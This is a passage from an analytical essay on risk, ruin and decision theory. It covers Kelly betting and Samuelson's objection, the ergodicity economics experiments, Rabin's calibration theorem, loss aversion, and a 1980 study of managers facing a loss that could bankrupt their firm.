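The last term is the typical growth rate, and ln W does not depend on f, so the stake that maximises expected logarithmic utility also maximises growth. If the player must stake everything or nothing, both rules reject the coin, because the square root of 150 × 60 is $94.87, less than the $100 in hand. Bernoulli's limit on stakes also appears in the table, where a player who stakes half of $100 risks $20 to win $25. His formula gives exactly $20 as the most that anyone with $100 should risk for an even chance of winning $25.

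### Samuelson's objection

In the long run a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than someone who follows any essentially different strategy. Kelly relied on the law of large numbers: over a long run the share of heads will almost certainly be close to half, so the bettor can plan for that. The economist Paul Samuelson disagreed in papers published in 1971 and 1979. A strategy that is very likely to come out ahead need not have the highest expected utility, because the rare cases in which it falls behind can matter enormously.

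Someone with Gabriel Cramer's square-root utility does best by staking half of their wealth on every toss, which gives no typical growth. After 100 tosses their median wealth is still $100, against $186 for the Kelly bettor, and if they both go on long enough the Kelly bettor will almost certainly be richer. Yet by Cramer's utility function the half stake is worth as much as a certain $346, and the Kelly stake only $254. The difference comes from the lucky runs, which this person values more than someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would. A more cautious person, whose utility is −1 divided by wealth, stakes about 12 per cent. They might object to the Kelly stake because some 14 per cent of Kelly bettors have lost more than half their money after 100 tosses.

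None of the three has made an arithmetic mistake. Kelly's theorem shows what will almost certainly happen, but that is a reason for them to change their stakes only if the almost certain outcome is what they care about.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) studies someone who chooses a strategy once and lets wealth compound over a very long horizon. It proves that, for the standard family of utility functions, to which all three of these people belong, expected utility comes to depend on a single frequency of good and bad results. With logarithmic utility, this is the typical frequency. With any other member of the family, it is one whose probability vanishes as the horizon grows. A person who maximises expected money bets everything on Peters's coin because of histories in which 71 per cent of the tosses come up heads, the same rare histories that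 keep the average high. Each person also behaves like a Kelly bettor with the wrong odds. Cramer's player acts as if heads came up 56 per cent of the time, and the cautious player as if it came up 47 per cent.

Some people may both want great wealth and dread ruin. Eden and colleagues represent them with the utility function w − 1/w, which is almost a straight line for the rich but falls without limit as wealth w approaches zero. In their example, a stock gains 10 per cent in 95 periods out of 100 and loses 80 per cent in the others, while cash loses 3 per cent every period. An investor who puts everything in the stock can typically expect about 1 per cent growth a period, so ruin becomes less and less likely over time. But an investor with this utility function still holds only 87 per cent in stock, and values the plan as highly as certain growth of 4.3 per cent a period. Someone who wanted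 wealth as much but did not dread ruin would hold only stock and value it as highly as certain growth of 5.4 per cent. Over 100 periods, this difference in growth compounds to a factor of about three.

An investor with this dread need not give up that much. Eden and colleagues show that the investor can get the whole 5.4 per cent by splitting the money into two funds at the start and never moving money between them. One fund holds only stock. By my calculation from their formula, the other holds about half stock and half cash, which protects the investor if the first fund collapses.

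Fear of ruin could explain a good deal of caution that looks excessive. An economist who watches the investor will almost certainly see wealth grow, conclude that the investor is nearly indifferent to risk at those levels, and be puzzled by the missing 13 per cent of stock. The investor holds less stock because of improbable histories in which wealth falls close to zero. This also makes the explanation very hard to test, because the data contain almost nothing about how the investor feels near zero. Eden and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They take no position on whether it is rational to let such improbable events decide, and they ask whether expected utility is a sensible guide over very long horizons.

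### Taste or circumstance

Peters (2019) proposes a different answer in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*. He argues that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists ask whether a quantity is ergodic, meaning that its average over a crowd equals its average over time. The research programme that grew out of this, ergodicity economics, goes further than observing that Kelly and Bernoulli agree.

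Peters and Gell-Mann compare two ways of repeating a gamble. If every toss adds $50 or takes $40 whatever the player's wealth, the change in dollars is ergodic, and a player who maximises its expected value also gains most over time. If every toss multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, the change in dollars is not ergodic, but the change in the logarithm of wealth is. A person who only wants wealth to grow as fast as possible will therefore ignore risk in the additive gamble and behave like Bernoulli's merchant in the multiplicative one. Bernoulli used the logarithm to describe how people value money, but Peters and Gell-Mann use it to describe how wealth grows, and they conclude that "we have no need for the concept of utility."

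The two accounts differ on the additive coin. A person with logarithmic utility and $100 refuses a toss that adds $50 or takes $40, and keeps refusing until their wealth passes $200. A growth maximiser accepts at once. Collins also simulated this version, and after 1,000 tosses all 10,000 players were ahead. But 54 per cent of them had fallen below zero at some point in the first 100 tosses. If the game ends at zero, the growth maximiser has accepted a bet that ruins most players.

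Ergodicity economics is hard to use as an explanation of ruin aversion, because it predicts caution towards the coin that can never take a player's last dollar but not towards the coin that can. Collins concludes that the theory would need an extra assumption to produce a response to ruin. He also finds nothing in growth maximisation that would account for loss aversion.

In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply to Peters on behalf of decision theorists. Peters charges that expected utility assumes ergodicity, as if people could collect the average of what happens to their copies in parallel universes. They answer that a probability-weighted average is a way of ranking options that applies even to one person choosing once, and nobody has to receive that average. I think they are right about this, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't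 involve crowds or repetition.

In their counterexample to maximising average growth, a person starts with $10,000 and goes through three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which is certain to leave a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by ten in each round, except that 1 time in 10,000 it multiplies it by 10^−200,000. B ends with $10 million more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and virtually everyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare loss is so large that wealth under B shrinks by an average of about 19 powers of ten a round, compared with 3 under A.

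Someone who defends growth could object that three rounds are not the long run. Over 100,000 rounds B would almost certainly meet its disaster and A would come out ahead, though A's player would also have practically nothing. But nobody gets 100,000 rounds, and Doctor and colleagues point out that for any finite number of rounds they can bring the problem back by making the disaster rare enough and severe enough. The example counts equally against Bernoulli's logarithm, which also ranks A above B. It also shows that someone who refuses every risk of ruin may have to accept losing practically everything for certain, which here is the only way to avoid a 3 in 10,000 chance of losing everything.

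Evolution may favour caution towards risks that strike a whole family together, but it gives no general support to the idea that people evolved to maximise growth over time. Kendiukhov (2024), in *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems*, simulated a thousand agents who held beliefs about the odds of Peters's coin. In each generation, the ten whose beliefs best predicted growth over 1,000 tosses survived and bred. The survivors came to put the chance of tails at about 61 per cent, and their pessimism increased roughly tenfold when a toss could also multiply wealth by zero. But the selection rule rewards agents for predicting a single player's growth, which nearly guarantees this result. Collins tried a different rule, in which a player's winnings become children and each child tosses its own coin. Players who accept the bet then increase in number by about 5 per cent a generation, and they head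 for extinction only if all siblings share one toss.

Peters and Adamou (2026) extend the argument beyond the two coins in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, first circulated in 2018. They show that for almost any smooth utility function, there is some way for wealth to evolve that makes the function growth-optimal. This generality is also a weakness, because an economist who can choose the dynamics afterwards can explain any choice at all. Toda (2023), a mathematical economist, objects that Peters never defines the economic problem he wants to solve. Peters and Adamou answer that dynamics come from a person's circumstances and can be measured or manipulated, so if an experimenter changes the dynamics, the person's apparent utility function should change too. Standard expected utility theory, at least with a fixed utility function applied to each bet separately, predicts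 no change.

### The Copenhagen experiment

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this on 18 people in a brain scanner in Copenhagen. Each person came in on two days and began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first watched 333 abstract images, each of which changed their balance, and learned what each image did. On one day, an image added or removed a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, it multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, without seeing the results. Each gamble was an even chance of one of two images. At the end of the day, the computer picked ten of their chosen gambles, played them out and paid the balance.

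The researchers used the choices to estimate how risk averse each person was, on a scale where 0 means maximising expected money and 1 means logarithmic utility. Growth maximisers should move from 0 on the additive day to 1 on the multiplicative day. The average move was 1.001, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and every participant moved in the predicted direction. The most common values were about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. A cruder count fits the prediction only in part. In the 25 choices where expected money and logarithmic utility recommend different gambles, people took the logarithmic one 72 per cent of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted. They also took it 49 per cent of the time on the additive day, although growth maximisers should mostly have avoided it.

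Critics found other differences between the days. Doctor and colleagues, who had seen an early version, argued that it is much harder to work out the result of a string of multiplications than of a string of additions, and that people dislike gambles whose odds they can't judge. They also objected that Meder and colleagues treated every choice as if it were the only one, although only the final balance counted. Collins noticed that the researchers had filtered the sequences of images to keep balances between 0 and 5,000 kroner. When he simulated the unfiltered sequences, 90 per cent of the additive ones fell below zero and 92 per cent of the multiplicative ones rose above 5,000. Participants had therefore learned from additive days without the worst losses and multiplicative days without the best gains, which alone might make people more careful on multiplicative days.

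In a second experiment, reported in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between hypothetical gambles, some additive and some multiplicative. People were more cautious with the multiplicative gambles only when they had to answer quickly.

The best evidence so far is a preregistered replication by Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters (2026), *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, again run in Copenhagen. They recruited 68 people and analysed 58, excluding mainly those who had not learned the images. This time the images came up at random with no filter, the balance stayed on the screen, and the result of each of the 160 choices appeared immediately and changed the balance. Pay was proportional to the final balance and averaged 500 kroner.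 All 58 people were more cautious in the multiplicative session, where the group estimate was 1.06, compared with 0.10 in the additive session. When Skjold and colleagues ran the same analysis on the 2021 data, the growth model again beat a fixed utility function.

Individual taste for risk still mattered, since people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. But the shift between sessions was far larger than the differences between people, and it appeared within minutes. I consider it established that the way a gamble compounds affects how much risk people accept in the laboratory, though a replication by a group with no stake in the theory would help.

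It is unclear whether the participants were maximising the growth of their wealth. Collins raised this problem about the first experiment, and it also applies to the second. A person with logarithmic utility over everything they own would be almost risk-neutral over a few hundred kroner. Someone with 1,000 kroner in the game and 99,000 outside it should have a measured risk aversion of about 0.01, but the participants' was about 1. They treated the balance on the screen as if it were their whole fortune. Growth maximisation can't explain why they ignored their other wealth, and Meder and colleagues make no claim about decisions over real wealth.

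The replication also revives an objection by Adam Goldstein. He argued that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who plans over many rounds will accept additive bets they would refuse singly, because they can stop taking risks after losses and take more after gains. Collins replied that the first participants never saw their results and so could not adjust, but participants in the 2026 design could. Skjold and colleagues tested growth maximisation against someone with a fixed utility function who weighs each choice alone, and a planner of Goldstein's kind may be a closer rival.

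Both experiments are limited as evidence about ruin, because no participant could lose their own money and a balance near zero in the additive game did not stop the player from winning the next bet. In real life, people with nothing face interest charges or default, and Skjold and colleagues mention this difference as a possible reason why caution in the additive session was a little above zero. That session was the only one in which a run of losses could take a balance to zero, and people took more risk in it.

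## Refusing to risk $100 to win $200: can ruin explain caution over small stakes?

Much of the evidence that people are averse to risk and loss comes from bets far too small to ruin them. In the best known of these, around 1960, Paul Samuelson offered his lunch colleagues $200 if they called a coin toss correctly, against a loss of $100 if they did not. He was recalling the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's definition of a coward as someone who refuses two-to-one odds on a coin even when he may pick the side. Samuelson (1963) recounts in *Risk and Uncertainty* that one distinguished scholar refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain," but was willing to take a hundred such bets.

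### One toss or a hundred

Each toss has an expected value of $50, so a hundred are worth $5,000 on average. The series loses money only if the colleague wins 33 tosses or fewer, since 33 wins bring in $6,600 and 67 losses cost $6,700. The chance of that is about 1 in 2,300, and the chance of losing more than $1,000 is about 1 in 62,000. The worst result, a loss of $10,000, requires losing every toss.

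Samuelson nevertheless thought the answer inconsistent, and his proof works backwards from the last toss. If the colleague would refuse one toss at any level of wealth he could reach during the series, then whatever he has after 99 tosses, he would rather skip the hundredth, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to a single toss, which he has already refused. Someone who maximises expected utility and always refuses one toss must therefore refuse any number of them.

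Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. A hundred tosses at full size raise the possible loss from $100 to $10,000, while a hundred tosses of $1 against $2 would have kept it at $100 and made a gain nearly certain. He made the same argument about insurance companies, saying that insuring more ships does not make each of the insurer's owners safer unless more owners share the losses.

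The condition about every level of wealth matters when ruin is possible. Suppose the colleague had only $99 to spare before he lost his house. A single toss would give him an even chance of losing it, but a hundred tosses, settled together at the end, would cut that chance to 1 in 2,300. He could then sensibly refuse the single toss and accept the hundred. This would not contradict the proof, because a few wins would make him willing to take single tosses. Samuelson allowed for such cases, provided that losses at lower incomes are not infinitely bad. He also noted that someone at bare subsistence, for whom any loss is close to infinitely bad, might refuse both the single toss and the series.

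So a fear of ruin can produce the colleague's exact answer, but only if he has almost nothing to spare. If he has $1,000 to spare, the single toss could not ruin him and the series just possibly could, so ruin aversion would give him no reason to prefer the series. Bernoulli's stake formula gives a similar result, since a person with logarithmic utility should refuse the toss only if their whole fortune is below $200. Even though $100 then was worth roughly $1,000 in today's money, few established professors have so little money.

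### Why no prize is big enough

Samuelson faulted his colleague, but the economist Matthew Rabin drew the more radical conclusion that expected utility theory is a flawed explanation of such refusals (*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, 2000). His calibration theorem shows how sharply utility would have to flatten as wealth rises to produce them.

Suppose someone refuses, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Let the utility of the last $100 they own be one unit. Because they refuse the bet, gaining $110 must add at most one unit. They would also refuse it if they were $110 richer, so a second $110 adds at most as much as the last $100 of the first $110. Each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, so that $100 accounts for at most 10/11 of the utility of the first $110. Each further $110 therefore adds at most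 10/11 as much as the one before. The series 1 + 10/11 + 100/121 + … sums to 11, so no prize, however large, can be worth more than 11 units to this person.

Losses have no such ceiling, because money is worth more to a poorer person. Each $100 lost therefore takes away at least one unit, and losing $1,100 takes away at least 11. The person would also refuse the bet when poorer, so each successive $100 lost takes away more than the last, and losing $1,000 takes away at least 14 units. This person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Rabin lists many such pairs of small and large bets.

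| Someone who always refuses an even chance to | must also refuse an even chance to |
|---|---|
| lose $100 or gain $101 | lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum |

The result is even more extreme for Samuelson's colleague. If he refuses to risk $100 to win $200 on a coin flip at every level of wealth, any prize is worth at most two units of utility to him, and losing $200 takes away at least two. He must therefore refuse to risk $200 on a coin flip even for a billion. Rabin uses a prize of $20,000 and says that "even a lousy lawyer" could have someone declared insane for turning it down.

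The theory's absurd predictions mostly do not depend on assuming that a person would refuse the same bet at every level of wealth, which nobody has observed. Rabin shows that a person who refuses to risk $100 for $125 only while they have less than $100,000 must, when they have $90,000, refuse an even chance of losing $600 or gaining $36 billion. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) finds that small-stakes choices still lead to implausible predictions about larger stakes when choices are treated as partly random.

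Samuelson blamed his colleague's answer on the habit of treating near certainty as certainty, and invented a line for Gertrude Stein: "Epsilon ain't zero." Taleb similarly objects to treating small risks of ruin as if they were zero. But a losing series of a hundred tosses would usually cost only a few hundred dollars. Rabin calculates that expected utility could explain the colleague's refusal only if the colleague would value a dollar about 800 billion billion times as much when $10,000 poorer.

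The theorem covers every utility function over final wealth that flattens as wealth grows, including those that represent a fear of ruin, such as Bernoulli's logarithm. A person with logarithmic utility and $10 million would accept an even chance of losing $500 or gaining $500.03. In *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles, and Stock Market Participation* (2006), Barberis, Huang and Thaler offered clients of a US bank, whose median wealth was above $10 million, a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Of these clients, 71 per cent refused, and fear of ruin does not seem to explain why.

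### Everything else at risk

Taleb replies, as he does about Russian roulette, that risks accumulate and nobody takes a bet in isolation from the rest of their life. On this view, people in an experiment are responding to all the risks they run, and the experimenter mistakes this for an attitude to a single coin toss.

The reply is a good one for risks of death, which can only add up, since surviving a motorcycle ride does nothing to undo the harm of smoking. Money is different because a win on one bet can make up for a loss on another, so repeating the $200 against $100 bet endangers only the very poor. Someone who accepts every coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, and stops only when the money runs out, goes broke 62 per cent of the time if they start with $100, 24 per cent with $300 and 0.8 per cent with $1,000.

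Existing risks also make a small independent bet less worrying. The value of a $100,000 investment in an index fund has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about $15,000 over a year. The bet to win $550 or lose $500 has a standard deviation of $525 alone. But because independent risks partly cancel, adding the bet to the fund raises the total standard deviation by only about $9, while the expected gain is $25.

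This is a problem for loss aversion as well as for expected utility. Loss aversion makes people cautious because losses weigh more than equal gains, measured from a reference point. If the year will leave the investor thousands of dollars up or down anyway, a $500 bet will seldom decide whether the year ends in a gain or a loss. Barberis and colleagues found that a surprisingly wide range of theories have trouble explaining why people refuse such bets. Their solution was narrow framing, or judging a new gamble separately from the risks one already faces.

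In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) prove that when a person already faces a large enough independent risk, accepting any small favourable bet gives them at least as good a chance of ending above every level of wealth as refusing would. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept, however cautious they are. For one common bell-shaped distribution, the background risk needs a standard deviation of about $200 for a bet of $11 against $10, about $2,000 for $110 against $100, and about $10,000 for $550 against $500. The index fund's standard deviation exceeds all three within a year.

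The theorem also covers a floor that wealth cannot fall below. Mu and colleagues assume that a person would like to avoid the floor but assume nothing about how bad reaching it is, so it could be ruin. In the bet of $110 against $100, losing ruins the person if their other affairs would have left them less than $100 above the floor. Winning saves them if those affairs would have left them less than $110 below it. When the possible outcomes are spread widely enough, being saved is more likely than being ruined because $110 is a wider band than $100, so accepting the bet reduces the chance of ruin.

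Suppose a family has a 1 per cent chance of ruin, and every extra $1,000 of savings would halve it. Taking Samuelson's toss would lower the chance to about 0.97 per cent, and taking a hundred such tosses would lower it to about 0.05 per cent. The toss would raise the chance of ruin only if less than about $144 of extra savings were enough to halve it. For most people who face other risks, the fear of ruin is therefore a reason to accept the toss.

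These results depend on the bet being independent of everything else. A shopkeeper who borrows to buy more stock, or a bank employee who invests wages in the bank's shares, takes a bet that tends to lose when other things go wrong. Taleb is right that such risks build on one another, and refusing them may be prudent even when each looks favourable. Someone who needs the $100 for Friday's rent also has good reason to refuse. But an experimenter's coin toss is unrelated to the subject's job or health, and the wealthy bank clients were not short of rent money.

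People do not seem to combine their risks in the way Taleb's reply requires. Rabin and Weizsäcker revisit a 1981 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman put two choices on the same sheet of paper. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. If people don't combine two choices on the same page, they are unlikely to combine a small bet with larger risks such as their mortgage.

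Narrow framing also removes Rabin's paradox. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) describes a person who evaluates the gamble at hand separately from their existing wealth. In one version, this person always refuses to risk $1,000 for $1,050 but accepts an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining $80,050. By Rabin's theorem, someone who cares only about final wealth could not make both choices.

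Taleb could still argue that people follow a rule of thumb, refusing fifty-fifty bets because small losses were once dangerous. That would explain the caution by past ruin, and the laboratory results cannot refute it. But it would also mean that a millionaire who refuses a fifty-fifty bet to win $550 or lose $500 is making a mistake, and Taleb argues that such caution is not a mistake.

### How much heavier is a loss?

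The colleague's explanation was loss aversion, and it fits everything he told Samuelson. Suppose he gave losses more weight than equal gains and judged a series of tosses by its final total. He would refuse one toss if losses counted more than twice as much as gains. He also said he would refuse two tosses, which give a 1 in 4 chance of winning $400, an even chance of winning $100 and a 1 in 4 chance of losing $200. To refuse those, he would have to count losses at least three times as much as gains. He would still accept a hundred tosses, even if he counted losses a thousand times as much, because the whole series is so unlikely to end in a loss.

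Three is well above the average loss-aversion coefficient, which a 2024 meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues put at about 1.96, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.82 to 2.10, based on 607 estimates from 150 articles. At 1.96, someone who counts dollars in this simple way would narrowly accept Samuelson's toss. Yet in a 1992 experiment by Redelmeier and Tversky, only 45 per cent of people said they would accept an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500, so the majority behaved as if losses counted more than four times as much as gains.

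The wording of the question accounts for much of this caution. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the Descriptive Value of Loss Aversion in Decisions under Risk*, report that 78 per cent took the same gamble when the alternative was "$0 with certainty." David Gal, a marketing researcher, argues in CFA Institute's *What Does Loss Aversion Mean for Investors?* (2018) that people refuse small bets out of inertia. People asked whether to accept a bet can say no and leave things as they are, but about half take the bet when they have to choose between receiving $0 and an even chance of winning or losing $10.

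Ert and Erev also tested this with real money. They asked Israeli students whether they would play an even chance of winning or losing 10 sheqels, about $2.70. For half of the students, they wrote the amount as 1,000 agoras, the same sum in smaller coins. Only 32 per cent of the agora group agreed to play, against 53 per cent of the sheqel group. When the question offered "0 with certainty" as the alternative, 49 per cent of the agora group chose the gamble. Ruin can't easily explain these differences, because the stakes were the same. These students could lose only part of a fee they had just received, but in a follow-up, 72 students who could lose money they had earned in another task showed no sign of loss aversion either. When they chose between an even chance of winning or losing 10 sheqels and the same bet at 20, 58 per cent chose the larger bet.

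How loss averse people appear also depends on the list of bets they are offered, as Eldad Yechiam and Dana Zeif argued in 2025. Many experiments offer gains of up to $40 but losses of only up to $20. A $20 loss is then the worst on the list, while a $20 gain is middling, so people who judge amounts by their place on the list will seem to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Ert and Erev found a similar effect when they varied one list of gambles. Subjects looked loss averse when the gamble with the same expected value as the safer option was among the worst on the list, but not when it was in the middle.

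Of the influences on loss aversion, only the size of the stakes suggests that ruin matters. In Ert and Erev's second study, loss aversion appeared only when the stakes were high, which a fixed loss-aversion coefficient cannot explain. Ruin aversion can, but so can any utility function that flattens with wealth, and students in a laboratory are nowhere near ruin. Theorists also disagree about whether loss aversion grows with the stakes. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), the penalty on losses fades as the stakes rise, so a person refuses a small favourable bet but accepts the same bet scaled up.

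## Managers facing a loss that would bankrupt the firm

Unlike students who risk part of a laboratory fee, firms can go bankrupt, and managers sometimes have to choose between options that all lose money. Prospect theory predicts that people will usually take a gamble rather than accept a sure loss equal to the gamble's average loss, because a loss twice as large feels less than twice as bad. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky found that people would gamble even when the gamble was worse on average. Of 95 people, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds, an average loss of 3,200, to a sure loss of 3,000.

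If people preferred a gamble to a certain loss of the same expected value, however large the loss, a manager would rather toss a coin for the firm's survival than accept a certain loss half as large as one that would bankrupt it.

### The exception for intolerable losses

Kahneman and Tversky argued that the difference between losing 1,100 and losing 1,200 seems smaller than the difference between losing 100 and losing 200, "unless the larger loss is intolerable." Their example was a loss that would force someone to sell their house and move to a worse neighbourhood. Aversion to losses may increase sharply near that point, so someone who gambles to avoid smaller losses may become cautious. Kahneman and Tversky thought such reversals might be fairly common, since large losses often make people change how they live.

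Kahneman and Tversky, however, treated choices near a ruinous loss as a disturbance, because they thought such choices reflect the particular consequences of losing that amount and not a "pure" attitude to money. Their 1992 formula has no point at which losses become intolerable.

Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the loss-aversion coefficient rises only modestly with the stakes, but is very large when a loss could be ruinous or threaten a person's way of life, and may even be infinite. This description of what people do is as strong as anything Taleb claims. It is also hard to fit into the prospect theory formula, which multiplies every loss by the same coefficient, 2.25. If that coefficient were infinite, losing a dollar would be unbearable too. The formula would need a separate coefficient for ruinous losses and a rule for deciding which losses are ruinous.

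In prospect theory, people become less sensitive to each further loss as their losses grow. But Barberis (2012) notes in a footnote to *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics* that a person losing a large fraction of their wealth will be very sensitive to any further loss. He also cites evidence that the theory still works when the stakes are high, from game shows with large prizes and from experiments in poor countries, where an American research budget can cover stakes that are large relative to local incomes. High stakes are not necessarily ruinous, though, since a game-show contestant can lose the prize without losing their house.

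Even a finite aversion to ruin can reverse the theory's prediction. Suppose a firm can accept a sure loss of $10 million or take an even chance of losing $20 million or nothing. With the 1992 parameters, losing $20 million is 1.84 times as bad as losing $10 million, and the 50% chance of losing it gets a weight of 0.45. The gamble is therefore only 0.84 times as bad as the sure loss, so the theory predicts that the manager will gamble. But if the larger loss would bankrupt the firm, and the manager considers bankruptcy at least 2.2 times as bad as losing $10 million, the sure loss becomes the better choice.

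### Seventy-five managers and a $20 million loss

In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) gave managers choices in which a loss could bankrupt the firm. Several writers had already suggested that ruinous losses would change people's choices, but there was almost no evidence beyond a few interviews.

They measured attitudes to risk with a model by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. It takes every result x that falls short of a target t, raises the shortfall to the power α, and weights it by its probability:

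risk = sum of p × (t − x)^α, over all results x below t

The number α describes how quickly a shortfall gets worse as it grows. At α = 1, losing $20 is twice as bad as losing $10. At α = 0.5 it is only 1.4 times as bad, and the manager will gamble to avoid a sure loss. At α = 2 it is four times as bad, and the manager will take the sure loss. So α plays much the same role as the exponent of 0.88 in prospect theory, except that Fishburn's model uses unweighted probabilities.

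A computer program found each manager's α through a series of choices, with the target always at zero. It began by offering a sure loss of $10 or an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. Choosing the gamble meant that α was below 1. The program then made the $20 loss more likely, and added a prize to keep the average result the same. For example, the manager might choose between losing $10 for sure and a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of losing $20 and a 5 per cent chance of winning $180. The program varied the probability until the manager was indifferent. At that probability p the two options are equally risky, so p × 20^α = 10^α, which gives

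α = log(1/p) / log 2

Someone who is indifferent when the chance of losing $20 is 70 per cent has an α of about 0.5.

A manager who took the sure loss at the start then faced a different set of choices, between a small chance p of losing $20 (and otherwise no gain or loss) and an even chance of losing $10 or winning a few dollars. Here α = log(1/(2p)) / log 2, so a manager who was indifferent at p = 10 per cent would have an α of 2.3. A manager who would not accept any chance of losing $20 would have an infinite α.

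The researchers recruited 237 managers from 53 firms in the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands, and 224 gave usable answers. Three of the five groups imagined risking up to $200 of their own money. The other two imagined risking their company's money, knowing that the researchers would judge them by the profit from their choices. When no loss threatened the firm, 158 managers (71 per cent) were risk seeking. Half had an average α below 0.5, well under prospect theory's 0.88.

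Laughhunn and colleagues concluded that these attitudes were stable across the groups, since their test on α showed no significant difference. But in their data, 82 per cent of the 122 managers who imagined using their own money were risk seeking, against 57 per cent of the 102 who imagined using the company's. A gap that wide would very rarely arise by chance. It could reflect the larger sums, which ran to $4 million, or the prospect of being judged, but either way managers were more cautious with the company's money before anyone mentioned bankruptcy.

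The ruin experiment involved only one group, 75 West German and Dutch managers, about half of them vice presidents or above. The program multiplied all their sums by 100,000, so the smallest sure loss was $1 million. The researchers told them that losses would reduce profit without endangering the company, except that a single loss of $20 million would cause severe liquidity problems and possibly bankruptcy. The managers then chose between a sure loss of $10 million and an even chance of losing $20 million or nothing.

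The theories differ on what the managers should have done. Because the two options lose the same on average, an expected-utility maximiser whose utility flattens as wealth grows will take the sure loss, whether or not the larger loss is ruinous. Prospect theory's formula favours the gamble at any scale. With the 1979 exception, the theory can account for managers who gamble over ordinary losses but become cautious once bankruptcy is possible. Managers who followed Taleb's rule that benefits never offset a risk of ruin would refuse any chance of losing $20 million, and their α would be infinite.

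Without the threat of bankruptcy, 41 of the 75 managers were risk seeking. With it, 48 were risk averse, and α rose for 59 of the 75. The 1979 exception suggests a shift in this direction, and one this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The best-known number from the study is misleading. Laughhunn and colleagues write in the abstract that when they introduced ruinous losses, "64% switched to risk averse behavior." But 64 per cent is the share who were risk averse under the threat of bankruptcy, 48 out of 75, including those who had been risk averse all along. Near the end of the paper they report that 44 per cent of those 48 had been risk seeking when no loss was ruinous. So 21 managers switched from risk seeking to risk averse, and the other 27 had not been risk seeking in the first place.

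| | Risk averse with ruin possible | Risk seeking with ruin possible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk seeking without ruin | 21 | 20 | 41 |
| Risk averse without ruin | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Total | 48 | 27 | 75 |

Of the managers, 21 (28 per cent) switched to risk aversion and 7 (9 per cent) switched away from it. These counts match the paper's figure of 7.0 on the standard test for such switches, which divides the square of the difference between the two counts by their sum.

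The 28 per cent figure includes some noise, because managers often gave inconsistent answers. Altogether, 28 managers changed sides when bankruptcy became possible, but 26 of the 75 had also changed sides between the $1 million and $2 million choices, neither of which threatened the firm. The evidence for ruin aversion is that the later changes went three to one away from the gamble, and that most of the managers who did not change sides still became less willing to gamble.

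It is also hard to separate the effect of the bankruptcy threat from the effect of the size of the loss. The ruinous choice had stakes five times larger than any this group had seen before, and nobody was shown a $20 million loss that the firm could survive. Two other groups faced the same fivefold increase with no mention of bankruptcy. In one, α did not change reliably, and in the other there was weak evidence that it varied with the stakes. But their largest losses were $200,000 and $200, so they are a poor comparison for a $20 million loss.

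Two results in the table are awkward for Taleb. The 34 managers who were cautious when the firm was safe cannot have been avoiding bankruptcy, unless they did not believe the researchers, so ruin does not explain all their caution. The other result is that 27 managers preferred an even chance of bankruptcy to losing $10 million. On the 1992 weights, they must have thought bankruptcy less than 2.2 times as bad as that loss, which is far from infinitely bad.

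Taleb could fairly reply that the 27 managers who gambled were not risking their own ruin. A manager can find another job after a bankruptcy, and *Skin in the Game* is largely about people who take risks whose consequences fall on others. Some managers may also have thought that the safe option, losing $10 million, would ruin the firm too, only more slowly, and gambling can be prudent in that case. The study can't separate these explanations.

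Senior managers had a higher α than junior ones, and the gap more than doubled when bankruptcy was possible. The Dutch managers were more cautious than the Germans in both conditions, and the threat of bankruptcy roughly doubled that difference too. Nationality, rank and type of firm explained 10 per cent of the variation in α without the threat and 30 per cent with it. So people differ a great deal in how they respond to ruin, perhaps more than in how they respond to ordinary losses, and a single ruin-aversion coefficient for everybody would describe them badly.

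Laughhunn and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not random and that the choices were hypothetical. The hypothetical choices are a serious weakness here, because a manager considering imaginary losses has little reason to feel the fear that is supposed to change the choice, and may also find it easy to be brave. It is unclear which way this biases the result.

### Coffee executives with real money to lose

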